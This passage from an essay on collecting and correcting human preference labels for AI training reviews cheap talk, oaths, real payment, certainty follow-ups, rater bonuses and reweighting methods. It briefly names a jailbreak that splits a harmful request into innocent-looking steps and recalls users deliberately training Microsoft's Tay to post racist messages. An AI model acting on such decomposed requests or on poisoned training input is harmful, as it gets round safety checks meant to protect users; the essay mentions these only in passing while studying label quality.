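| Which of two responses to a prompt is better | Binary choice, with "equal" and "can't judge" as options | Whether near-ties all go to one feature, such as caution |
| Which prompts training should get right first | Strength of preference or willingness to pay | Whether the answers predict which whole model raters prefer |
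| Which failures do the most harm | Cases from different prompts side by side, with shared reference cases | Whether separate groups respond to the number of victims |
| How much users will like a response | A score for one response at a time | Whether the score survives once users learn the outcome |

A developer should generally use binary choices unless she has to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. When she does and the gains are ordinary improvements in quality, asking raters how much they would pay is worth the small extra cost, with real payments on a subset to check whether raters exaggerate unevenly. If people could be hurt, she should ask raters how many would be affected, how likely the injury is and how long it would last, then multiply the answers herself.

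## Getting raters to answer as if the consequences were real

Even when a question is well designed, the rater doesn't bear the consequences of her answer. If she labels "see a doctor today" as the better reply to a stranger with chest pain, she won't spend the afternoon in a waiting room or pay the $200 bill. Economists have tried to make survey respondents answer as if they would face such consequences by warning them about hypothetical bias, asking them to swear an oath, convincing them that their answers count, or charging them real money. AI researchers have rarely tried these remedies on raters, but they have found that raters label differently depending on what they know about how a developer will use the labels and what they believe the AI can do.

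### Cheap talk

A cheap talk script warns people about hypothetical bias just before they answer. The best-known script comes from *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods* (Cummings and Taylor, 1999). Cummings and Taylor told students that people vote for a public good more often when no money will change hands, and asked them to vote as if they would really have to pay. The students then supported the good about as often as students who did have to pay. In auctions for a sports card, however, John List found that a similar warning reduced the bias among ordinary collectors but not among experienced dealers, so it may not work on professional raters either.

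*Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) combined 67 studies and found that cheap talk lowers stated values by about 20%. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) reports that in Penn and Hu's earlier meta-analysis, cheap talk reduced the gap between stated and real spending by 41%. The first figure is a percentage of the stated value and the second is a percentage of the gap, so the two can be consistent. If people say they would pay $40 for something but really pay $20, lowering the stated value by 20% brings it to $32, which shrinks the gap from $20 to $12, or by 40%.

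The same 20% cut removes a larger share of the gap when people exaggerate less. If the real value is $20, a stated value of $28 would fall to $22.40, which removes 70% of the $8 gap, and a stated value of $22 would fall to $17.60, below the real value. But Penn and Hu found that the script works better when the actual bias is larger. It also works better for public goods, with a reminder about budgets and substitutes, and in combination with other remedies.

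Cheap talk is harder to apply to preference labels. If a script lowered the value raters place on both responses by 20%, they would still prefer the same one. To change the label, the script has to lower one value more than the other, so the developer must tell raters which kind of response they overvalue. Survey researchers know that people usually overstate what they would pay, but nobody knows whether raters choose cautious medical advice too often or too rarely. If the developer tells raters they choose it too often, they will probably choose it less, whether or not the claim is true, because paid raters want to give the answer their employer expects.

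An auditor can check for this by also giving the script to raters with real stakes. A script that corrects hypothetical bias should barely change their answers, since their choices already have consequences. In the earlier example of laptop recommendations, 60% of ordinary raters preferred response A, compared with 45% of raters who would receive the recommended laptop. Suppose the script lowers the first figure to 47%. If it also lowers the second to 33%, it is making both groups less likely to choose A instead of correcting the bias. Developers should keep cheap talk out of labeling instructions until a script passes this test.

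### Oaths

An oath asks people to be honest without telling them which way they are likely to err. In *Preference Elicitation under Oath* (2013), Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues asked participants to swear on their honor to answer honestly before they bid in an auction. In some auctions, the researchers set the item's value for each participant so they could check whether the bids were honest. Bids under oath were more accurate than bids in any other version of the auction, including those with real money. When participants bid to protect dolphins, the oath reduced both very high bids and bids of zero.

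An oath suits labeling better than cheap talk does because it corrected errors in both directions. But it can only bring out a judgment the rater already has. Someone who has never had to choose between a day's wages and a visit to the doctor can sincerely swear that she prefers the cautious reply. An oath may also become less effective with repetition. Participants in the experiment signed once, before a short task, whereas a rater who has to tick a box every morning to get paid will probably stop noticing the oath.

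Nobody seems to have tested an oath on AI raters. An oath is easy to add, so a developer might as well give one to a random half of its raters and check whether their labels are closer than the other raters' to choices made with real stakes.

### Consequentiality

In 2007 Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued that people will answer some questions truthfully, without any warning or oath, if they believe that the answer matters. Suppose a woman values a cleaner river at $20, and a survey asks her to vote on a plan that would cost her $50 in tax. Let q be the chance that her vote decides the matter. Voting yes instead of no changes her expected gain by

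q × (value − tax) = q × ($20 − $50).

This is negative for any q above zero, so she should vote no. If she valued the river at $60, it would be positive and she should vote yes. If q is zero, neither answer is better for her.

The argument holds only if the woman cares about the result and expects the government to collect the tax. If payment is voluntary, she can vote yes to get a fundraising drive started and then give nothing. The vote must also have only two options, because with three she might abandon her favorite to stop the one she likes least. Her answer must not affect later offers either. If she thinks a no will lead the government to propose a cheaper plan, she may reject a price she would be willing to pay.

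In an experiment at a sports card show, Carson, Groves and List found that people voted similarly whether their vote was certain to count or only might count, and differently when it could not count. Crane reports that consequentiality reduced the gap between stated and real spending by 95%, which would bring a stated value of $40 down to $21 if the real value is $20. But the article describes the remedy as stressing the importance of honest responses, which is a weaker condition than the theory requires. The 95% also comes from comparing studies that differ in other ways. The incentive to be honest can be tiny. If q is one in 10,000, a false yes costs the woman an expected 0.3 cents, which the pleasure of supporting a good cause could easily outweigh.

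Labels meet few of these conditions, because raters don't have to live with the result and developers pool their answers instead of holding a vote. Pooling can reward dishonesty. Suppose a developer averages ten raters' harm scores for a response. Nine of the scores average 40, and the tenth rater thinks the right score is 60. If she answers 60, the average is 42, but if she answers 100, it is 46, which is closer to what she wants. She has more reason to exaggerate if she believes that her score matters.

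Asking raters to choose between two responses limits this problem but doesn't remove it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of raters who choose each response determines the gap between the two responses' scores. A rater who considers A only slightly better than B, but expects 90% of the others to choose A, may choose B to keep the gap small.

Making answers consequential therefore works better for the final choice between models than for individual labels. For example, a developer could ask 50 people to choose between two finished versions of an assistant by majority vote, then have them all use the winning version for a month. Each person has a reason to vote honestly because the vote decides which version they will use.

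### Real payment

The most direct way to give a rater a stake is to offer to sell her something. Under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, which dates from 1964, her best strategy is to say honestly what the item is worth to her. She states the most she would pay, and a computer then draws a random price. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys at that price. Otherwise she buys nothing.

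Suppose an AI service is worth $6 to her and every price from $0 to $15 is equally likely.

| Bid | Effect | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | She misses bargains at prices between $3 and $6 | $0.90 |
| $6 | She buys whenever the price is below $6 | $1.20 |
| $10 | She sometimes pays up to $10 for something worth $6 | $0.67 |

If she bids b and values the service at v, her expected gain is (vb − b²/2)/15, which is highest when b equals v. She can't save money by bidding low, because her bid determines whether she buys, not what she pays. But bidding $7 when the service is worth $6 to her reduces her expected gain by only 3 cents, so she has little reason to work out which value is right.

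Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, applied this method to AI-written text. The 117 participants rated four anonymous models' responses to three prompts, one of which asked for an email to a manager. Each participant then chose a model and bid up to $15 for it from a promised bonus. The average bid was $6.70. Each extra point for style, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a bid $0.52 higher, which was not statistically significant. Karim concludes that people notice differences in style but won't pay more for better style.

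The evidence for this conclusion is weak, mainly because nobody paid. Participants read the rules of the auction, but Karim did not carry out the purchases and accepts that the bids were hypothetical or only weakly incentivized. The auction format does not make up for this, since Penn and Hu found in a 2018 meta-analysis that auctions reduce hypothetical bias little more than a simple vote does. The result is also imprecise, with a margin of error for an extra point of style that runs from about −$0.76 to $1.79. The upper end would be a substantial premium on a $6.70 bid. Each participant bid only once, so the study compares bids by different people, who may differ in income and in how much they need an AI model.

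Selling text is also a problem because a rater who has read an answer already has most of its value. A developer could let her try two models on a few of her own questions, promise her a month's free use of the one she likes less, and have her bid to upgrade to the other. Her bid measures the difference in value between the models, which is what the developer needs to know, and she can't get the upgrade without paying for it.

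Real payment is the most convincing of the economists' remedies for things that raters would use themselves. It is too expensive to use for every label, but even a few hundred real purchases would show whether stated amounts exaggerate some improvements more than others. Payment can't correct raters' mistaken beliefs. To correct those, raters need better information, such as hindsight simulation provides.

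### People who know they are training an AI

Developers can also make labeling feel consequential by telling raters that an AI will learn from their labels. Researchers have tested how knowing this affects people's choices in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

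Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, asked 213 people to respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10. The researchers told about half the participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers, which gave them $1 to $3, than the other participants did. The difference was about 0.36 standard deviations.

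*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports that, across five experiments, people shifted toward fairness when told that their answers would train an AI. In the second experiment, some participants trained an AI that only other people would face. They rejected unfair offers about as often as those who trained an AI for themselves, so personal gain can't have been the only motive. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than people who were told nothing about training, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The shift persisted when participants came back to play again, even though the researchers told them that their answers would no longer train an AI.

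Participants in the 2023 experiments gave up very little money. Rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if the computer picked that round for payment, and it picked one round in 24, so the expected cost was about 0.6 cents. The researchers also showed the training groups, but not the other participants, a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder, so some of the effect may have come from feeling watched.

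Everyone in the experiment was playing for real money, so the shift is not a cure for hypothetical bias as economists define it. People who knew nothing about training had only to decide whether to take $2, while those training an AI could also consider whether an AI should offer people $2. A developer who wants to predict which offers people will accept should use ordinary behavior, because for that purpose the shift is a new bias. The answers people give when they know they are training an AI are more useful for deciding how it should divide money, since ordinary behavior could teach it that a $2 offer is fine because people take it.

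Most preference labels are meant to show how an AI should behave, so this kind of awareness is more likely to improve them than to spoil them. The case would be stronger if people had clearly thought about what the AI would learn. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. Accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which the researchers interpret as intuition rather than deliberation. But someone who had thought carefully and wanted a fair AI would also have rejected those offers.

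Kool is not sure that participants were thinking about the AI. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, he suggests they "could just be taking the easy way out" by rejecting offers that felt unfair.

People can also misunderstand what they are teaching. Participants in the 2023 study were not told how the AI would learn. If the AI learns by imitation, a participant who rejects a $2 offer to make it more generous might only teach it to reject $2 offers itself. Raters should therefore know that choosing a response makes similar responses more likely. Some people will have worse aims than fairness. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours of its launch.

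Awareness may have less effect in a large project, where each rater has little influence. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), people chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner, and their choices trained an algorithm that made one more division. People chose more generously when the algorithm learned from them alone than when it also learned from one other person or from 99 others. Those who were the only source of training data were about equally generous whether the algorithm's decision affected them or only strangers. The published version, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (2025), concludes that large datasets reduce people's sense of responsibility and give them an excuse for selfishness.

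Carson and Groves's theory predicts that people will vote honestly if their vote has any influence at all. But the experiment suggests that the amount of influence matters in moral choices, and a rater who supplies a few hundred labels out of a million has very little. It's also unclear how much people care about an AI that can't affect them. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports a related experiment in which people who knew that their choices would affect a future generation were more generous only if the algorithm could harm them as well. This conflicts with the second ultimatum experiment, perhaps because the games were different.

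Developers should tell raters truthfully what the labels are for and who will receive the responses, then measure how this changes the ratings. Half of the raters could answer "Which response would you want if this were your question?" and the other half "Which response should the assistant give to people who ask this?" The two groups should be separate because raters who get used to answering as AI trainers on one task may keep doing so on the next. A large difference between the groups would show that answers to the two questions can't be combined in one dataset.

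### Beliefs about what the AI can do

A rater who thinks seriously about consequences has to predict them, and when an AI acts on its own, those consequences depend partly on how competent it is. Suppose an AI agent can upgrade a company's database in ten minutes, or in two hours if it backs up the data first. Skipping the backup is better if the agent never makes mistakes, but could be disastrous if it makes one.

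*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* tests whether raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities affect their labels. Some participants watched a simulated self-driving car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than people who had seen the good driving. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would show the stronger preference for caution about two times in three.

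The size of this effect is uncertain. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The researchers also excluded 121 of the 259 participants, 113 through quality checks and 8 at random to make the groups equal in size, and ignored every answer given with less than extreme confidence.

The paper uses a simulation to estimate how a rater's mistaken beliefs about an agent's errors affect the agent's performance. The agent learns to cross a grid with dangerous cliffs, but takes a random step a fixed share of the time. When half of its steps were random, it scored an average of −7.4 with labels from a simulated rater who knew this, and −8.5 with labels from one who assumed it made no errors. When it made no errors, it scored 7.9 with the rater who assumed this and 3.5 with the rater who expected half its steps to be random. Accurate beliefs weren't always best, though. With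 10% random steps, the agent scored higher with a rater who assumed no errors than with one who knew the true rate (3.1 against 1.5).

Raters who judge an agent's plans should therefore see a random sample of its recent work, including its failures. The paper distinguishes this from manipulation, in which a developer picks misleading examples to get the labels she wants. Even an honest sample can make raters too cautious, because the labels will train a later version of the agent that may make fewer mistakes, so the developer should update the sample after each round of training. Such a sample matters less for rating a finished answer, since the rater can judge the text without guessing what the AI will do next.

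### Training raters and rewording the question

Even raters who take the consequences seriously may consider different consequences from the ones the developer's formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this in a simple driving game where a car loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for collecting a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal.

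Suppose the car starts six moves from the goal. Path A takes it three moves away and collects a coin, which scores −3 + 1 = −2. Path B takes it three moves closer and scores −3. Path A has more points so far but leaves the car nine moves from the goal, while Path B leaves it three. With the best possible finish, A ends with −2 − 9 + 50 = 39 points and B with −3 − 3 + 50 = 44. One common formula assumes that people compare the points so far, so it predicts that they will prefer A, while another assumes that they compare the quality of the decisions and predicts that they will prefer B.

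The researchers tried to get people to follow one formula or the other.

| Method | Toward points so far | Toward quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the calculation, then collect labels in the same game | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach the calculation, then collect labels in a different game | Clear shift | No shift |
| Change only the question | Small shift | No significant shift |

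The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked which path "has better immediate outcomes" to direct attention to points so far, and which "reflects better decision-making" to direct it to decisions. In a version of the game with random events, they asked which path people preferred "to start with", to make them consider the expected result. But the only significant shift was toward judging the quality of decisions.

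Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that teaching people to calculate the quality of decisions tired them out before they reached the second game. The untrained participants also already came close to judging by the quality of decisions, so training had less room to change people's answers. Each group had only nine or ten people, so a few unusual participants could have changed the results. Following the formula they were taught also didn't guarantee a better model. People who learned to compare the points earned so far did so reliably in the same game, but a model trained on their labels performed worse than one trained on untrained participants' labels.

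Neither method gives raters a stake in the outcome, so neither directly addresses hypothetical bias. Rewording the question is still an easy way to tell raters which consequences to consider. For example, the developer of a medical assistant could ask "Which reply would leave this person better off in a month?" instead of "Which reply do you prefer?", because the first question is closer to what she wants to know. She should randomly assign raters to the old and new wordings and compare both sets of labels with a benchmark, because even a carefully chosen wording can shift answers in an unintended direction. Teaching raters an explicit calculation is worth the effort only for long tasks with measurable costs, and the lesson has to be short.

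### Bonuses for agreement

Pay is the one real stake raters have in their answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study how a developer can use it to encourage careful work when labels have no single correct answer. In their model, a rater either considers a pair carefully or picks at random, and the developer can't see which. The developer can pay a bonus when some of the rater's labels match an expert's, or match the rater's own labels when given the same pairs again.

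They compare a fixed bonus for reaching a target with a bonus that rises steadily with the rate of agreement. Under both schemes, the developer does worse than if she could observe the rater's care directly. When the number of checks, n, is large, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the fixed bonus and 1/n for the rising one. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 would cut the loss to about 44% of its original size with the fixed bonus and to 25% with the rising one.

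In this model, a rater can agree more often only by being more careful, but real raters can also guess what their colleagues will choose. Suppose a developer pays 10 cents whenever a rater agrees with a randomly chosen colleague. A rater who prefers the direct reply, but expects 70% of her colleagues to choose the cautious one, earns an expected 3 cents for an honest label and 7 cents for a dishonest one. If many raters reason this way, the labels will show almost unanimous support for caution, and the reward model will learn a large score gap that few raters believe in. Whitfill and Slocum's raters had an incentive of this kind, because they earned bonuses for agreeing with one another.

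Comparing raters' labels with an expert's encourages raters to guess what the expert thinks. Liu and colleagues favor checking whether a rater agrees with herself, which doesn't punish an honest minority opinion. But a rater who always picks the longer response will agree with herself every time without reading either response.

Bonuses can reduce carelessness, but they don't give raters a stake in what a response is worth to the person who receives it. Developers should offer bonuses only for pairs in which one response is plainly better, because a rater's honest answer will then usually match their guess at what most raters would choose. For contested questions, developers should pay a flat rate and tell raters that disagreeing with others will never reduce their pay.

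## Correcting labels after they are collected

Oaths, payments and better instructions help only if a developer uses them before the rater answers. A developer who already has 100,000 labels needs a correction that works afterward. Economists have such a correction for surveys, but it relies on a property of survey errors that errors in most labels don't share.

### Certainty follow-up

Economists correct hypothetical answers with a certainty follow-up question. When someone says she would pay, the researcher asks how sure she is and counts an unsure yes as a no. An influential early example, *Using donation mechanisms to value nonuse benefits from public goods* (Champ, Bishop and colleagues, 1997), compared hypothetical donations to an environmental project with real ones.

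Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether they would donate $20 to clean up a river, and 60 say yes. Of these, 24 rate their certainty at 10 out of 10, 6 at 9, 10 at 8, and 20 at 7 or lower. If the researchers count any yes below a certainty cutoff as a no, the average donation falls from $12 with no cutoff to $8 with a cutoff of 8 and $4.80 with a cutoff of 10.

| Answers that count as yes | Number | Average per person |
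|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | $12.00 |
| Certainty of 8 or more | 40 | $8.00 |
| Certainty of 10 | 24 | $4.80 |

If 30 people would really donate, the true average is $6. A cutoff of 8 corrects too little, and a cutoff of 10 too much. A researcher who knows about the 30 donors can choose 9, which leaves 30 yes answers, and report that the method removed all the bias. A researcher who doesn't know would have no basis in the survey for choosing 9.

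Certainty follow-up's most impressive result is a 99% reduction in the gap between stated and real spending, which Crane reports from Penn and Hu's 2018 meta-analysis. But Moore, Bishop and colleagues (2009) explain in *Accounting for Respondent Uncertainty to Improve Willingness-to-Pay Estimates* that researchers properly set the cutoff by comparing survey answers with real payments, and that the best cutoff has ranged from 7 to 10. They call the choice "completely arbitrary" when there is no payment data. To the extent that the studies behind the 99% figure used real payments to choose their cutoffs, the figure shows that some cutoff usually fits, but not that researchers could have picked it in advance.

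Penn and Hu (2023) examined cutoffs in a second meta-analysis, *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*. They found that certainty follow-up works better than cheap talk, and that it can remove the bias completely or overcorrect for it. Numerical scales and verbal answers such as "definitely sure" can be equally effective. However, Penn and Hu left out eight outliers, and when they put them back, none of the factors they studied had a statistically significant effect.

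Applying a cutoff from earlier studies to new goods is a fairer test. Blomquist, Blumenschein and Johannesson (2009), in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias using Follow-up Certainty Statements*, offered pharmacy patients in Kentucky programs to manage diabetes, asthma or blood lipids. Some patients answered hypothetically and others could really buy. These are the estimates of average willingness to pay:

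| | Diabetes | Asthma | Lipids |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yes answers | $38.90 | $33.24 | $27.87 |
| Certainty of 8 or more | $28.64 | $19.03 | $22.65 |
| "Definitely sure" only | $17.36 | $9.69 | $21.76 |
| Real purchases | $19.78 | $10.27 | $20.41 |

The cutoff of 8, which had worked in environmental studies, removed between 54% and 70% of the gap. Counting only "definitely sure" answers gave results within $2.50 of real purchases every time. That question has only two possible answers, so researchers also have little room to choose a cutoff that happens to fit. But the samples were small, and the margin of error for the diabetes comparison is about $11.

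Recoding can also match the share of people who donate without matching the average amount. Moore and colleagues analyzed a survey in Madison, Wisconsin, about donations for radio transmitters to track young whooping cranes. In the hypothetical version, 55% said they would donate, while 26% of the group asked for real donations gave money. Counting only yes answers with a certainty of 8 or more reduced the hypothetical share to 25%. But the estimated average fell only from $69.38 to $33.86, compared with $21.21 for real donations. One reason is that 19% still counted as willing to give $100 after recoding, while only 6% of the people asked for a real $100 donation gave it.

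### Why developers can't flip unsure labels

Recoding makes sense in surveys because a mistaken answer is almost always a yes, and an unsure yes is the most likely to be mistaken. Blomquist and colleagues report that 212 people in their experiments said no to a hypothetical offer and then received a real one, and none of them bought.

When a rater chooses between two responses, her doubt doesn't indicate the direction of any error in her label. If she hesitantly prefers the cautious reply, the developer has no reason to record that she prefers the direct one, and can only give her label less weight. Stated amounts, like those that Whitfill and Slocum collected, are an exception, because a rater who doubts that she would pay $6 for a better response has probably named too high a figure.

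Giving less weight to labels from unsure raters changes the result only if one side has a larger share of unsure raters than the other. Suppose 70 raters prefer the cautious reply and 30 the direct one, and an unsure rater's label counts a quarter as much as a sure rater's. If 40 of the 70 and 6 of the 30 are unsure, the weighted totals are 30 + 10 = 40 and 24 + 1.5 = 25.5. The cautious reply's share falls from 70% to 61%. If half of each side is unsure, the share stays at 70%.

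Confidence is also a poor indicator of hypothetical bias and scope insensitivity. A rater with nothing at stake can be certain that a stranger should see a doctor today, and the customer who believed the chatbot's false claim about 8K resolution was also certain. Weighting by confidence helps with unstable labels, but it doesn't show whether a rater would still give a stable label if the choice had real consequences.

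When raters' choices are unstable, a retest can suggest how much weight to give each label. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports repeat rates of 74% for "much better" choices and 59% for "slightly better" ones. If every rater has a weak preference on every pair, these rates imply that she picks her usual favorite 85% of the time when she says "much better" and 71% of the time when she says "slightly better". The best weight for an independent vote that is right with probability p is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.7 for "much better" and 0.9 for "slightly better". A "slightly better" label would then deserve about half the weight of a "much better" one, though this estimate is rough because only 29 "slightly better" choices were retested. The researchers instead kept only the "much better" pairs, 291 of 821 usable judgments.

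Confidence in a label can come from a model instead of the rater. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small model on some of the human labels and had it label the remaining pairs. They weighted each new label by 2 × (P − 0.5), where P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the response the small model prefers. A probability of 60% gives a weight of 0.2, and 90% gives 0.8. Models trained this way, with human labels for 20% or 30% of the data, did better than models trained with human labels for all of it.

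They measured success by whether another reward model scored the trained model's responses above those of its starting point, so the result shows agreement with that reward model, not with users. The method could also strengthen a bias that raters share. If 90% of raters prefer needlessly cautious replies to medical questions, the small model will learn to predict this preference confidently, and those labels will get four times the weight of labels on questions where raters split 60 to 40.

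### What filtering removes

Many developers drop doubtful labels, which makes their results look better. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) tested models that predict human judgments about which of two driving paths is more threatening. Accuracy was 79% to 83% on all cases. After the researchers removed cases on which people disagreed, accuracy rose to 93% for the smaller model and 100% for the larger one. Removing those cases made the test easier, but a car still has to drive through the disputed situations.

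In safety data, the disputed cases are often the important ones. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) used seven AI judges to identify harmful responses, and kept only the responses that no judge or at least five judges called harmful. This raised agreement among the judges from 0.23 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before filtering, agreement was lowest, at about 0.10, for attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking steps. The filter probably removed many of these attacks, which a safety model needs to learn to recognize.

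Filtering can also remove the evidence about magnitude. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), an AI filter kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, which made up 11.8% of 92,840 pairs from two public datasets. In one dataset, the filter classified 82% of the preferred responses as unsafe, because the raters had marked the safer of two responses even when both were unsafe. Removing pairs of harmful responses is reasonable when the aim is to teach refusal, but an auditor needs them to find out whether raters distinguish a large harm from a small one.

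Light filtering can still help. *SAFER* (2025) used a reward model's internal features to find suspicious safety pairs, and safety scores were highest after it removed 4% of the data. The paper attributes the lower scores at higher removal rates to the loss of rare borderline cases. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons of summaries. The set with a natural range of agreement produced the most accurate model, ahead of the set with the highest agreement. But the high-agreement model's scores tracked experts' ratings of factual consistency much better, so the best choice depends on what the developer wants the model to learn.

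Before dropping a disputed label, the developer should find out why raters disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes failures to follow the task, such as judging the prompt instead of the response, from unclear policies and from differences in values. The developer can drop labels when raters failed to follow the task, but should rewrite unclear policies and keep disagreements that reflect different values, because they are informative.

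One way to preserve disagreement among people is to train an AI rater to predict how they split. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) does this with scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities. One such rule penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If 60% of people prefer A, the average penalty is 0.24 for a forecast of 60% and 0.40 for a forecast of 100%. The AI rater therefore minimizes its average penalty by forecasting the actual split.

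### A rationality parameter for each label

The Bradley-Terry model can also allow some labels to be more reliable than others. Write b for the rationality parameter, which measures how closely choices follow the scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(r_A − r_B))).

When b is 1, this is the usual formula. When b is 0, the rater is guessing, and her label has no effect on the scores. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version in which each rater has her own parameter. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every label its own, based on an AI judge's estimate D of the probability that the label reflects a cognitive bias:

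b = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which b falls to one half, and k controls how sharply b falls. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a label with D = 0.3 gets b = 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets b = 0.05. With these settings, the formula comes close to deleting every label that the judge suspects, rather than adjusting labels gradually.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. For example, people often think that a woman described as a committed activist is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on the simulated labels and then used it to train a language model.

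On the larger dataset, the language model answered 67.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 42.4% before training. With a fixed b, it answered about 1.7% correctly, as expected, since no fixed positive b can overturn a three-to-one majority. With equal numbers of biased and correct labels, it answered 82.7% correctly with the method and 47.9% without it.

These are large improvements, but they may come almost entirely from the judge. Compared with a fixed b, the method raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most 1 point for the four types on which the judge was less than 55% accurate. The researchers compared their method with fixed and random values of b, but not with training on the judge's own choices, so it's unclear what the simulated human labels contributed. For the larger dataset, they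 also used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to find the types on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores for those.

Contested questions have no known answers to check the judge against. Suppose raters split evenly between a cautious and a direct reply, and the judge is slightly biased toward caution, so it sets D at 0.3 for labels that prefer the cautious reply and 0.5 for the others. With the settings above, the reward model learns a gap of about 3.8 points in favor of the cautious reply. Under the ordinary formula, a gap of that size means that 98% of raters prefer the cautious reply, when only half of them do.

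Horter and colleagues tested an inaccurate judge by adding random noise to its estimates. Even when its accuracy fell to 57%, the adjusted values of b still favored correct labels on balance. But they didn't retrain the models with the noisy estimates, and random noise is much less dangerous than a judge that errs in one direction. They acknowledge that letting an AI model reinterpret what people say they prefer risks paternalism, and defend the practice by saying that psychologists have established these biases in experiments. That defense is much weaker for a dispute about how cautious medical advice should be.

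Lowering b for a whole topic can even backfire by widening the fitted score gap. If 73% of raters choose A, the gap is 1 when b is 1 but 2 when b is 0.5, because a larger difference is needed to explain the same majority among less reliable raters. Multiplying each label's penalty by 0.5 would leave the gap at 1. The judge therefore has to distinguish between labels on the same question. When Horter and colleagues based b only on whether the situation made bias likely, accuracy on their smaller dataset was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed b. Accuracy was 54.6% when they based b on the chosen response.

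### Rescaling harm scores with anchor items

To restore magnitudes that raters have compressed, which weights can't do, a developer can add anchor items. These are cases of known size that show how a group of raters uses the scale. No published study seems to have tried this on harm labels, but the canteen scenario shows how it would work.

Suppose separate groups give average harm scores of 35, 50 and 65 when the spoiled rice makes 4, 40 and 400 people ill for two days. Each tenfold increase adds 15 points, so a score s corresponds to

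N = 4 × 10^((s − 35)/15)

people. A new food poisoning case with an average score of 57.5 would be equivalent to about 126 people ill for two days.

This works only if the scores rise clearly with the number of victims. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 100 ratings has a margin of error of about 5 points. If scores rise 15 points per tenfold increase in victims, that error can put the estimate off by a factor of about 2 in either direction. If the anchors had averaged 35, 37 and 39, the same error could put it off by a factor of more than 300. Scores at the top of the scale cannot be corrected either. When the anchors' scores are flat or capped, the developer should go back and record the number of victims directly.

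Someone also has to decide what values to give the anchors. The number of people who fall ill is part of the scenario, but treating 400 cases as ten times as bad as 40 is a moral judgment. Many people would accept that judgment, but comparisons between kinds of harm are harder. Putting a leaked medical record on the same scale requires deciding how many days of vomiting would be equally bad, and people who think some harms can't be added up will reject the question. If the developer chooses these values alone, the "corrected" scores will reflect the developer's priorities but appear to be the judgment of hundreds of raters. A panel that includes people exposed to the harms would be a better choice, and the developer should report how the ranking of failures changes under other reasonable values.

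### A correction procedure

All of these corrections need evidence from outside the labels to show which way the labels err. The developer should therefore set aside a random sample of items before any filtering and collect benchmark judgments for them, such as choices with real stakes.

Moore and colleagues ask why anyone with real payment data would still need a survey. For labels, the reason is cost, because using a few thousand benchmark judgments to correct a million labels could cost far less than collecting a million benchmark judgments. But the benchmark has to measure what the developer cares about. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) covers 5,168 comparisons of medical answers, and in 46% of them clinicians rated the preferred answer no higher on harmlessness than the other. Adjusting labels to match a better measure of preference would therefore not necessarily make a medical model safer.

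The correction should be as simple as possible. In the earlier laptop example, 60% of ordinary raters preferred response A, compared with 45% of those who would receive the recommended laptop. Suppose A recommends the more expensive laptop. The gap in Bradley-Terry scores is then ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 for ordinary raters and ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20 for those who would receive the laptop, so ordinary raters score the expensive choice about 0.61 points higher. If 70% of ordinary raters prefer the expensive laptop in another pair, subtracting 0.61 lowers the gap from 0.85 to 0.24, which predicts that 56% would prefer it with real stakes.

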